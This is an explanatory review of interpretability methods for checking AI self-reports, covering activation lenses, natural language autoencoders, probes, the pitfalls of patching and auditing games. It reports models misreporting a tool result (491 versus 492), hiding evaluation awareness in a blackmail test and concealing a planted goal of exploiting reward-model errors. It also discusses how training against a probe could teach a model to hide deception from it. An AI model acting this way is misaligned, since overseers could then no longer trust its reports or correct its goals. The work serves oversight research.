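In one experiment, the model was asked to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". Replacing the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" changed the answer to "Rugby".

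To test whether other representations of a concept would work equally well, Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors using Lindsey's method and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of a vector's variance. They rescaled the two parts to the same size and repeated the swap. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside it. That 5% disappeared when they held the relevant J-space values at their normal level. Most of a concept's representation therefore seems to have little direct influence on what the model reports.

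A model can also use information that isn't in the J-space. Given a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, the model supplied an adjective, but the lens never showed the word "adjective". When the researchers asked what part of speech came next, "adjective" appeared in the lens as the model read the same passage. The question had put the information into a form the model could report. As in *Don't Ask*, asking a question may change the state that a checker is trying to read.

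The lens can also reveal reactions that don't appear in the model's answer. The researchers asked the model to choose between two outcomes and wrote the start of its reply so that it picked the one it normally rejects. The rest of the reply defended that choice in 88% of cases. Just after the forced choice, however, the word "BUT" was prominent in the lens, much more than when the reply began with a choice the model preferred.

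The lens cannot directly show a concept that needs several tokens. It also doesn't show how concepts relate, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" could reflect many different thoughts. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. Well-practised behaviour may also bypass the J-space. Anthropic reports that when its researchers blocked the J-space, Claude could still converse normally and recall simple facts. A hidden tendency that had become automatic might therefore never appear in the lens.

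### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders describe activations in full sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied them to several Claude models, including Opus 4.6. They start with the model they want to study, called the target, and make two more copies of it:

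- The verbaliser receives the target's activations at one token and writes a description of them.
- The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.

The idea is that a good description should contain enough information to recover the original numbers. The researchers measure the error, or loss, by squaring the difference between each original number and its rebuilt value, adding up the squares, and averaging over many tokens:

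loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original list of activations and ĥ is the rebuilt one. To make the loss easier to interpret, they compare it with the error from always guessing the average activations, h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the fraction is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

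Without further training, a copy of the target writes nonsense when it receives activations in place of a word. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and describe what a language model would need to consider to predict what comes next. They trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the target's activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This typically raised the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then trained both copies together by reinforcement learning, rewarding the verbaliser for descriptions that led to better reconstructions. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

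This training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true or readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. But the first stage of training also taught the verbaliser to reproduce Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be considering, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

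A score of 0.7 also leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and that 30% could be important. Gurnee and colleagues found that 6% to 7% of a concept vector's variance accounted for nearly all of its effect on reports.

### Changing the model by editing its description

The reconstructor makes it possible to test whether a description captures something the target uses. The researchers edit the description, turn both versions back into activations and take the difference:

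Δ = rebuilt activations (edited) − rebuilt activations (original)

They rescale this difference and add it to the target's activations at the same token. If the description was right about what drives the model's behaviour, the behaviour should change to fit the edit.

In one test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. When they applied the edit strongly enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. The edit might also have just made the word "mouse" more likely, as concept injection can.

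Another test avoids this problem. The target model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and added the difference at a single token, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change. Because the edit didn't mention odd numbers, this is better evidence that the description captured information the model used to choose. But the behaviour was fragile, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate on the publicly available version of the model.

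### The tool said 492 and the model said 491

While testing Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic found that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one case, a user asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

Someone who checked only the arithmetic would have marked the reply as correct. But the model's instructions were to report results accurately, and a reader would reasonably assume that 491 had come from the tool.

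The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and then used that answer instead of the tool's result. They mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect only at the token where the model gave the wrong result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model noticed the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive.

An attribution graph supports the first part of this account, that the model used its own calculation. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more strongly than the feature for the tool's 92. The graph is much weaker evidence about whether the model meant to mislead anyone.

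### Suspicion that the model doesn't voice

Natural language autoencoders can also help to detect evaluation awareness when a model doesn't mention it. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether Opus 4.6 will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, the model chose not to, and its written reasoning gave no hint that it suspected a test. But the autoencoder's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

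To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and produced a description for each token. A transcript counted as showing awareness of a test if another model judged that at least one of its descriptions did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

By this measure, awareness was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, reports 16% for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and below 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

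Of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding tool, the method flagged two (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers use 4% as a rough estimate of the method's false-alarm rate, though with only 50 transcripts the true rate could be much higher.

Nobody can look up what the model really believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure changes when the belief should change. They did this in three ways:

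- They compared tests with real use. The measure was generally higher on tests.
- They added a direction to the model's activations that represents being tested, or subtracted it. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the measure and subtracting it lowered it.
- They had Claude rewrite test questions to sound more like messages from real users. In one case, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a request from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. On all eleven evaluations, the measure fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

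The measure changed as expected even in transcripts with almost no voiced suspicion. The three results are good evidence that it tracks something related to being tested, but weaker evidence that it tracks a belief, because the text also differs between tests and real use, and between original and rewritten questions. The two flagged coding transcripts also show that the topic of evaluation can trigger the method.

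The percentages aren't calibrated either. A figure of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test, or that it believes it is being tested 20% of the time. The figure depends on the rule that one description out of 50 is enough. Suppose each description has an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test. The chance of at least one mention is:

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

With 100 tokens per transcript, the figure would be 63%, even though the model had not changed. The figures are therefore useful for comparing evaluations measured in the same way, but not for judging how suspicious the model is in absolute terms.

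The method can also miss suspicion, so a negative result doesn't guarantee that the model believed the test scenario was real. On the blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion more often than the method detected it. One reason is that the method sampled only 50 tokens from a reply that runs to thousands. But suspicion didn't appear in the descriptions even for tokens next to the words in which the model voiced it.

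Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that if a checker asks the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, the model might work it out only then, by connecting clues it hadn't connected earlier. Its answer might also be dishonest. The verbaliser receives the activations at only one token, so it has less to reason from, and it has been trained to describe them fully. The researchers speculate that this makes it more likely than the model's later answer to reveal what the model was representing at the time.

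### Confabulation by the decoder

The verbaliser is itself a language model, and it also makes things up. Its output for the rabbit couplet quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, but the text contained no such line. Someone who uses the verbaliser to check a model's reports for confabulation may therefore be relying on confabulated evidence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied claims that they could check against the text the target had read. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out individual claims from the descriptions and judge whether each was true. They found three signs that a claim is more likely to be true:

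- It concerns a general theme. When the text was about Korean historical records, the description correctly identified the topic but also named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention.
- It recurs at neighbouring tokens.
- Deleting it makes the reconstruction worse. This is a weak sign for any single claim, because the results varied a lot between texts.

False claims were usually related to the text, which makes them harder to spot. Further training didn't noticeably make them less common. The descriptions generally agreed with sparse autoencoder features, although the descriptions were often too specific for a precise comparison.

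All three signs come from claims about what a text says. Nobody has shown that they work equally well for claims about what a model believes or intends, which a checker can't look up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions mainly to suggest explanations, which they then test by other methods, as they did with the rigged tool.

### Asking questions about activations

Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. A checker can give an oracle the activations from a conversation and ask, for example, whether the model thought it was being tested. Anthropic trained its oracles on questions with known answers, such as how a model told to act like a pirate would behave, or whether a text's sentiment was positive. It also trained them to reconstruct the words before or after a given token. Unlike a probe, one oracle can answer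 questions about many properties, including some that were not in its training data.

This flexibility makes it harder to tell where an answer comes from. In Anthropic's example, a model's activations represent several facts about a user, but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle might infer this from the facts and attribute the conclusion to the model. A linear probe is less able to make such inferences because it only computes a weighted sum of activations, though it can still detect a related property instead of the intended one.

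When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, small changes to a question shifted the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. One version asked why the assistant had given an answer, while another asked a leading question, whether it had done so "out of ethical concern". The oracles also confidently invented explanations. Asked about a model's response to a question on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. These oracles had learned to answer questions from a single, narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse.

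A verbaliser receives no question, so its output can't be based on such a hint. If the output mentions a test, that is stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about one. But the output may never mention the property the checker cares about.

Both kinds of decoder also require a lot of compute. A natural language autoencoder generates roughly 500 tokens for each token it describes, so researchers can't run it on everything a model produces. A probe needs only one multiplication per activation. A developer could run a probe on every response and use a decoder only on the responses the probe flags, but this would leave out the cases the probe missed.

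## Why reading the internals does not guarantee the state

When a decoder turns a model's activations into the words "this feels like a constructed scenario", it is tempting to conclude that the model suspects a test. That conclusion holds only if several things are true:

- The reading reflects something the model has learned, and the method wouldn't produce it for any network at all.
- No rival account of the computation fits the same measurements equally well.
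- The model uses the pattern in ordinary runs, not just when a researcher alters it.
- The method gives the right answer in cases where the researcher already knows it.
- What the pattern does in the model amounts to suspicion and not, for example, to recognising the topic of evaluation.

Someone who finds nothing and concludes that the model has no suspicion must also show that the search would have found it.

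### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict emotional scenes. The researchers had run a very large number of tests without correcting for how many they ran. At the usual threshold of 5%, 1,000 tests on noise give about 50 false positives.

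*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows the same kind of mistake in a language model. The researchers gave BERT, an early language model, random weights and had it process 300 sentences from film reviews. Some activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could partly predict this from the activations. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss as chance, because even an untrained network turns different words into different activations. A probe can therefore learn which activations go with "wonderful", although the network has not learned that the word expresses praise.

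The remedy is to run the whole analysis again on copies of the network with random weights. If B is the number of copies and k is the number that score at least as well as the trained network, then:

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If the trained network beats all 20 random copies, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. This is good evidence that training put the information there or made it easier to read, but not that the model uses the information.

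### Many explanations for one small network

Even a real finding may not have a unique explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several ways to do this, including:

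- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both procedures give the right answer for every input, but their intermediate steps differ. If the network could talk and said that it had checked whether both inputs were 1, the report would be true of one procedure and false of the other.

The researchers first removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for interpretations of each circuit, meaning logical steps that fitted its activations, and found 45,543 in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

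They also started from the other end, with two candidate algorithms, and looked for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each match by patching. Suppose an algorithm has the intermediate step "A and B". Copying the value of this step from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should change the algorithm's answer from 1 to 0. If the match is right, copying the corresponding neurons' activations should change the network's answer in the same way. The score for a match is:

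interchange intervention accuracy = interventions where the answers agree / all interventions

The researchers found 159 matches with a perfect score, including matches for both algorithms. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as they increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

These networks are tiny, and large language models may be different. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer interpretations, so a model that has to use its capacity efficiently might also have fewer. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem, because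 several were often equally simple.

For someone who only wants to predict or control a model, it may not matter which explanation of its behaviour is right. It matters much more when checking a model's report of its reasons, because whether "I carried the 1" is true depends on which steps the model took. But a checker can accept some reports without knowing which explanation is right. For example, if the user's hint influences the answer in every explanation that fits the evidence, the checker can accept the model's statement that the hint influenced it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit.

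### When the mapping does the work

To match a network to an algorithm, a researcher needs a mapping that translates activations into the algorithm's intermediate steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there is no limit on the mapping's complexity, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof relies on a few assumptions, mainly that every layer retains enough information to identify the input and can lead to every possible output.

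The proof works because a complex enough mapping can carry out the algorithm itself, whether or not the network does. If the input can be determined from a layer's activations, the mapping can compute what the algorithm would have computed for that input. When the researcher intervenes on a step of the algorithm, the mapping can also produce activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

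Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings. They used sentences like the one about John, Mary and the milk, and an algorithm whose only intermediate step determines the order of the names. They tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models saved at many stages of training. With a complex mapping, the algorithm matched the models perfectly even when their weights were random. The 410-million-parameter version began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps of training, but the match was almost perfect from the start.

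When the researchers allowed only linear mappings, they came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. The restriction makes the result somewhat informative, because the match could have failed, as it did for the untrained model. But it also assumes that models store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some concepts non-linearly. A checker who allows only linear mappings may therefore miss a state, but lifting the restriction entirely can lead them to find states that aren't there.

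The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the mapping in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. But the mappings they trained did well on new examples of the same task, so testing on such examples doesn't remove the problem.

### Patching a route the model doesn't use

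An intervention that changes a model's answer looks like strong evidence about how the model works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how it can mislead. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input, x, to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Unit 3 does the copying. Unit 1 varies with the input but can't affect the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0.

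Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). They then patch from the second run into the first along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines units 1 and 2. The patch has to raise the sum of these two units from 1 to 5, and it changes both equally, so each rises by 2. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

Copying unit 3 would have given the same output. The patch used the variation in unit 1 to switch on unit 2. The researcher might conclude that units 1 and 2 carry the input through the network, although they contribute nothing in ordinary runs.

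Makelov and colleagues found what they consider the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They searched for directions that would make the model prefer the wrong name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. They found one in a multi-layer perceptron and one in the residual stream, then removed the part of each direction that can't affect later computation. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A figure above 100% means the patch reversed the preference on average.

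| Location | Whole direction | Without the disconnected part |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Most of the effect in the perceptron depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. Replacing all of the perceptron's activations slightly strengthened the preference instead of weakening it. The direction in the residual stream passed the test, so patching a single direction can also give a sound result.

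Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They applied the same test to unit 3 of the small network, which everyone agrees does the copying. The direction for unit 3 is (0, 0, 1), and part of it, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 1 × 0.8 = 0. Without this part, patching from 5 into 1 raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full change. The test would therefore reject the one unit that carries the signal.

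Wu and colleagues also note that the perceptron patch changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, because three such components together would change the answer. They also acknowledge that the labels in their small example are artificial, since a different choice of axes would make the misleading direction look like the genuine one. They say that choosing such axes in a real model would require mixing activations from separate components.

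The objection shows that removing the disconnected part isn't a reliable test by itself, but it doesn't make the perceptron result good evidence for a self-report. Wu and colleagues are right that the patch reveals what the network does when someone alters it in this way, and that may be all a person needs to steer the model. But a self-report is usually about what the model did when nobody was altering it. To confirm one, a checker also has to show that the pattern varies in ordinary runs and that later parts of the model respond to that variation.

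### Restrictions that give the claim content

A claim about a model's internals tells us more if it could easily have turned out false. Researchers can arrange this in several ways.

Researchers can decide beforehand what form an explanation may take, such as a linear direction or a small circuit. This leaves fewer explanations that fit the data, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that readers should treat the restriction as an assumption, not a finding.

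Researchers can also use more kinds of intervention. Two explanations may imply the same result when a component is removed but different results when it takes its value from another run. Adding a test may therefore rule out explanations that fitted all the earlier results, and it can't make a previously rejected explanation fit them all.

It is also important to test a direction on new examples. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that would make a model replace one particular fact with another. Wu and colleagues object that a search on a single pair of facts succeeds too easily, because the result fits a trivial algorithm that just returns the other run's answer. They recommend finding a direction with many examples and testing it on others.

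Suppose researchers find a linear direction in a model's activations that separates tests from real conversations. Suppose also that the direction still works on new kinds of test, that the same method fails in networks with random weights, and that swapping the direction's value between ordinary runs changes the model's behaviour. These results would be much better evidence that the model suspects it is being tested than a high score on the original examples, because each could have gone the other way. Other explanations might still fit.

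### A search that finds nothing

Restrictions that make a positive finding more convincing also weaken a negative one, because they narrow the search. A linear probe can miss a state that the model stores non-linearly. A natural language autoencoder leaves some variance in the activations unexplained, and the state could be in that unexplained variance.

Interventions can also miss a state, because disabling one copy of a hidden aim may have no effect if the model has another copy. Disabling components in pairs would catch this, but 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs. If there is a third copy, the test would need groups of three, and there are about 166 million of those.

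Reading a model's activations can miss a state that is inactive at the time. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes occurrent states, which are active now, from dispositional ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that a neural network's activations hold the occurrent states and its weights hold the dispositional ones. Someone could therefore read every activation in a conversation about cooking without finding a goal that becomes active only when the model handles money. To find it in the activations, they would need a prompt that brings it out, as a behavioural auditor would.

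The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that no search of components is sufficient. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes Cappelen and Dever's thought experiment, in which a module constrains how a brain behaves without being part of its neural circuits. Someone who studied only the firing of neurons would never discover the module. The example is less troubling for a language model, because its input, weights and activations together determine its token probabilities. However, a state could still be spread over so many components that nobody recognises it.

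A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence that a state is absent when the method often misses that state. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and a method detects such aims 60% of the time, with false alarms in 5% of models without one. An alarm raises the probability of a hidden aim to 75%, and no alarm lowers it to about 10%. If the method detects only 10% of hidden aims, with the same false-alarm rate, no alarm lowers the probability only to about 19%. To measure the detection rate, researchers need models they know have a hidden aim, but an aim they planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

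### Cases where the answer is known

To test a method for reading a model's beliefs, researchers need cases where they already know what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such cases for deception. To label a false statement as deceptive, a researcher has to know that the model believed otherwise and was trying to mislead someone, because it may instead have been mistaken or playing a role. Smith and colleagues discuss several workarounds and conclude that they are useful but not sufficient.

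In practice, researchers usually infer the label from behaviour. They might ask the model the same question in a neutral setting, for example, and treat its answer as its belief. How much this limits the method depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels. Suppose a probe is right 95% of the time, the labels are right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

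0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

A probe can be more accurate than the labels researchers use to test it. If some labels are wrong at random, the probe will look worse than it is. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a probe can score well by reproducing them. If researchers label all role-play as deception, for example, a probe that detects only role-play can get a high score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't observe their models' suspicions, so they tested whether their measure changed when suspicion should change. But they based their expectations of when a model should be suspicious on the text it reads and on how models behave.

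Inspection depends on behaviour for its calibration, but it can still be useful. Researchers can calibrate a method on easy cases, where the model has no reason to hide anything, and apply it to cases where behaviour is no longer a good guide. But they have to assume that an internal pattern means the same thing in both. A model that lies because it was told to may represent its lie differently from a model that lies for reasons of its own.

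Later training can also make a method unreliable. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception. The model may learn to deceive less, or to represent deception in a way that the probe no longer detects. The probe detects less deception in both cases, so the developer can't tell from its results which has happened. The same could happen with a text decoder or any other method. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some methods out of training and, after training, rechecking the others on cases where they know the answer.

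### From a mechanism to a belief or a goal

Even a pattern with a known role in the computation isn't yet a belief or a goal. According to Chalmers, that also takes a proposition and an attitude towards it. A proposition, such as "the bridge is large", combines concepts into a claim that can be true or false, which a single concept, such as "human", can't be. A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or supposing it for the sake of argument.

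For safety, it matters which proposition a model represents and what attitude it takes towards it. If a tool shows that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, because a model that represents a war may believe that one has begun or may be trying to start one. Chalmers therefore argues for propositional interpretability, which would explain a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions. His long-term aim is a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes, which he calls thought logging.

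He allows for generalised attitudes, which include the goals and models of the world that engineers already attribute to machines, without insisting that AI systems have minds. Even a thermostat could have these attitudes in a simple form, since it represents the current temperature and has a target temperature. A checker can therefore ask whether a model has a goal without settling whether it is conscious.

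It is less clear how to infer an attitude, such as a belief or desire, from a mechanism. Chalmers compares the task to a problem that the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis discussed in the 1970s. Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what he believes, wants and means, whereas Davidson's interpreter has only Karl's behaviour. Researchers with full access to a model are in Lewis's position. They have all the physical facts but still need a rule for deriving beliefs from them.

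Friedman and Duede doubt that current tools can provide this guarantee. A probe that separates true statements from false ones might instead be detecting what experts widely believe, because nearly all the examples would have the same labels either way. In one case they cite, a probe trained on affirmative statements failed on statements containing "not".

A probe could easily fail to distinguish belief from acceptance, since both can guide what someone does and fit with their other assumptions. A lawyer, for example, may accept that her client is innocent, and act on it in court, without believing it. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when the practical stakes change, whereas what someone accepts may depend on the stakes. Similarly, a model could treat a conversation as a possible test as a precaution, without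 representing a test as likely.

The same difficulty arises with plans. The philosopher Iwan Williams examined evidence that Claude plans the rhyme at the end of a couplet before writing the line. He found that a word the model hadn't chosen could still influence the line, which counts against calling the plan an intention, since intentions involve commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a fallback in mind and choose plans that leave it open. Both sides accept the same findings about the mechanism but disagree about whether to call it an intention.

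Friedman and Duede conclude that research should begin with behaviour in varied settings. They borrow an example from neuroscience, where researchers had studied how weakly electric fish respond to signals across the whole body. When the researchers later observed the fish catching prey, they realised that prey produce much narrower signals, which led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the training, the prompt, the available tools and the earlier conversation. They also recommend severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false.

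Friedman and Duede cite a study by Geng and colleagues as a model for such work. The researchers asked language models for their views, for example on banning single-use plastics, and observed related choices, such as whether a model picked reusable utensils. After the models read or debated more about the subject, both their stated views and their choices changed. Friedman and Duede point out that this finding is useful whether or not the models have beliefs. But this also means the study doesn't settle whether a model that says "I believe this" is right about itself.

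Friedman and Duede are right that whether a state deserves a name such as "belief" depends on what it does across many situations, and that a probe tested on one set of sentences can't show this. But their argument is weaker against a researcher who reads or alters the same pattern while varying the evidence and the stakes. If the pattern changes with the evidence but not with the stakes, and guides the model's choices, the researcher has a good reason to call it a belief. Behaviour alone might suggest the same conclusion, but it wouldn't show whether one state was responsible throughout, and a model that recognised the tests could change its behaviour. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that possibility, and they don't reject interpretability, though they expect it to be the smaller part of the answer.

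For checking self-reports, then, Chalmers gives the better account of what has to be shown, and Friedman and Duede are right that it can't be shown without behavioural evidence. The relative importance of inspection and behavioural evidence depends on the report. Inspection matters more for "I suspected a test but decided not to mention it", because this describes a single occasion on which the behaviour may reveal nothing.

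### Reports of feeling

No one has a case in which they already know whether a report of feeling is true. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) consider current models' reports unreliable, often because the models repeat what people would say. To make such reports more informative, they propose training models to answer many questions about themselves that researchers can check, while avoiding training that rewards any particular answer about feelings. They hope the models will learn to examine their own states and then apply this ability to questions that researchers can't check.

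Perez and Long would then test whether the answers are consistent across contexts and between similar models, whether the models keep to them under pressure, and whether inspection supports them. The experiments with imaginary agents give some support to the first part of this plan, because training on correct reports about some preferences improved reports about others. But all of those reports were about preferences. A model could learn to report its preferences accurately and still describe its feelings by imitating people, and its answers might still be consistent.

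Another approach is to judge a report of feeling by what caused it. If a model says it is distressed, researchers can ask whether the words come from an internal condition that also affects its other behaviour, or from a pattern it learned from human writing. This test can show that the report is grounded in an internal condition, but it can't establish that the condition feels like anything.

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg and colleagues (2025) found that prompts telling models to attend to their own processing often produced claims of some kind of experience. In an open model, suppressing features associated with deception and role-play made these claims much more common, and amplifying the features made them rarer. The researchers don't regard this as direct evidence of consciousness.

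The result is surprising if one assumes that a model claims to have experiences because it is playing a role. One interpretation is that the model is instead performing when it denies having experiences, as it was trained to do. But the features are named after the kinds of text that activate them, and they may do other things as well. Suppressing them might weaken a trained habit of denial without making the answers more accurate. Similarly, removing a direction associated with refusals made Gemma report more injected concepts but also raise more false alarms. Macar and colleagues could count the false alarms because they knew when they had injected a concept, but Berg and colleagues had no comparable way to check whether a model's claims of experience were true.

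Even if suppressing the features made the model more sincere, its reports could still be wrong. A model might represent "I have experiences" as true because it learned to describe itself the way people describe themselves.

Inspection can discredit a report of feeling more easily than it can confirm one. Researchers can discredit a report if they find only that the model would have produced the same words whatever its internal condition, for example because an instruction in the prompt or a trained phrase fully accounts for them. To confirm a report, they would have to identify the internal condition, show that it caused the report, and show that a system in this condition feels something. There is no agreed theory of consciousness that would let them take the last step.

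Discrediting the report also does not show whether the model has feelings. People often say "I'm fine" out of habit, and we cannot tell from the habit whether they are in pain.

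## How the two kinds of check perform on the same models

Researchers can directly compare behavioural audits with inspection by planting a state in a model, training the model to conceal it, and seeing which auditors find it.

### A hidden goal and four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues described one such contest in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The target was the model with a concealed goal that Lindsey and colleagues examined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how its trainers planted the goal in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained it on documents about a made-up University of Oxford paper on errors in reward models. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The paper listed 52 things that all reward models supposedly prefer, some harmless, such as chocolate in recipes, and others dangerous, such as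 not advising people to see a doctor. The trainers then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

An auditor had to find the single motive behind the odd behaviours to win. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people tried without knowing the motive, and three succeeded.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats this as a success for interpretability because the teams with interpretability tools did much better than the fourth team. But it also says that the fourth team had no access to the training data, so the contest doesn't show whether the winners needed to see inside the model or only needed the data. The training documents described the reward models' errors explicitly, so anyone who found one was close to winning. Anthropic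 has since said that the interpretability tools in its earlier experiments worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data.

### The same game with automated auditors

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), the player was an AI agent that could talk to the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time and often fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance of finding the goal, at least one would find it 75% of the time, but combining their findings would still require recognising the right report among the ten.

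Anthropic found that interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning. The main interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it helped only when the researchers had trained it on the same documents as the target model. When they trained it on text without those documents, the agents failed. People interpret a sparse autoencoder's features by reading the texts that activate them, so it can lead an auditor to an incriminating document as a search engine would.

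Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this shortcut when they repeated the game in 2026. They trained both a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences, on general text only. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game. A report won if it established that the target knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models. What helped depended on the data the agent could search:

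| Data the agent could search | Effect of the natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|
| None | Raised the win rate from under 3% to between 12% and 15% |
| Pretraining text, including the Oxford documents | No benefit, because plain search already worked well |
| Pretraining text and all later training data | Raised the win rate |

The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any of these conditions. It showed features for particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of a reward model's bias.

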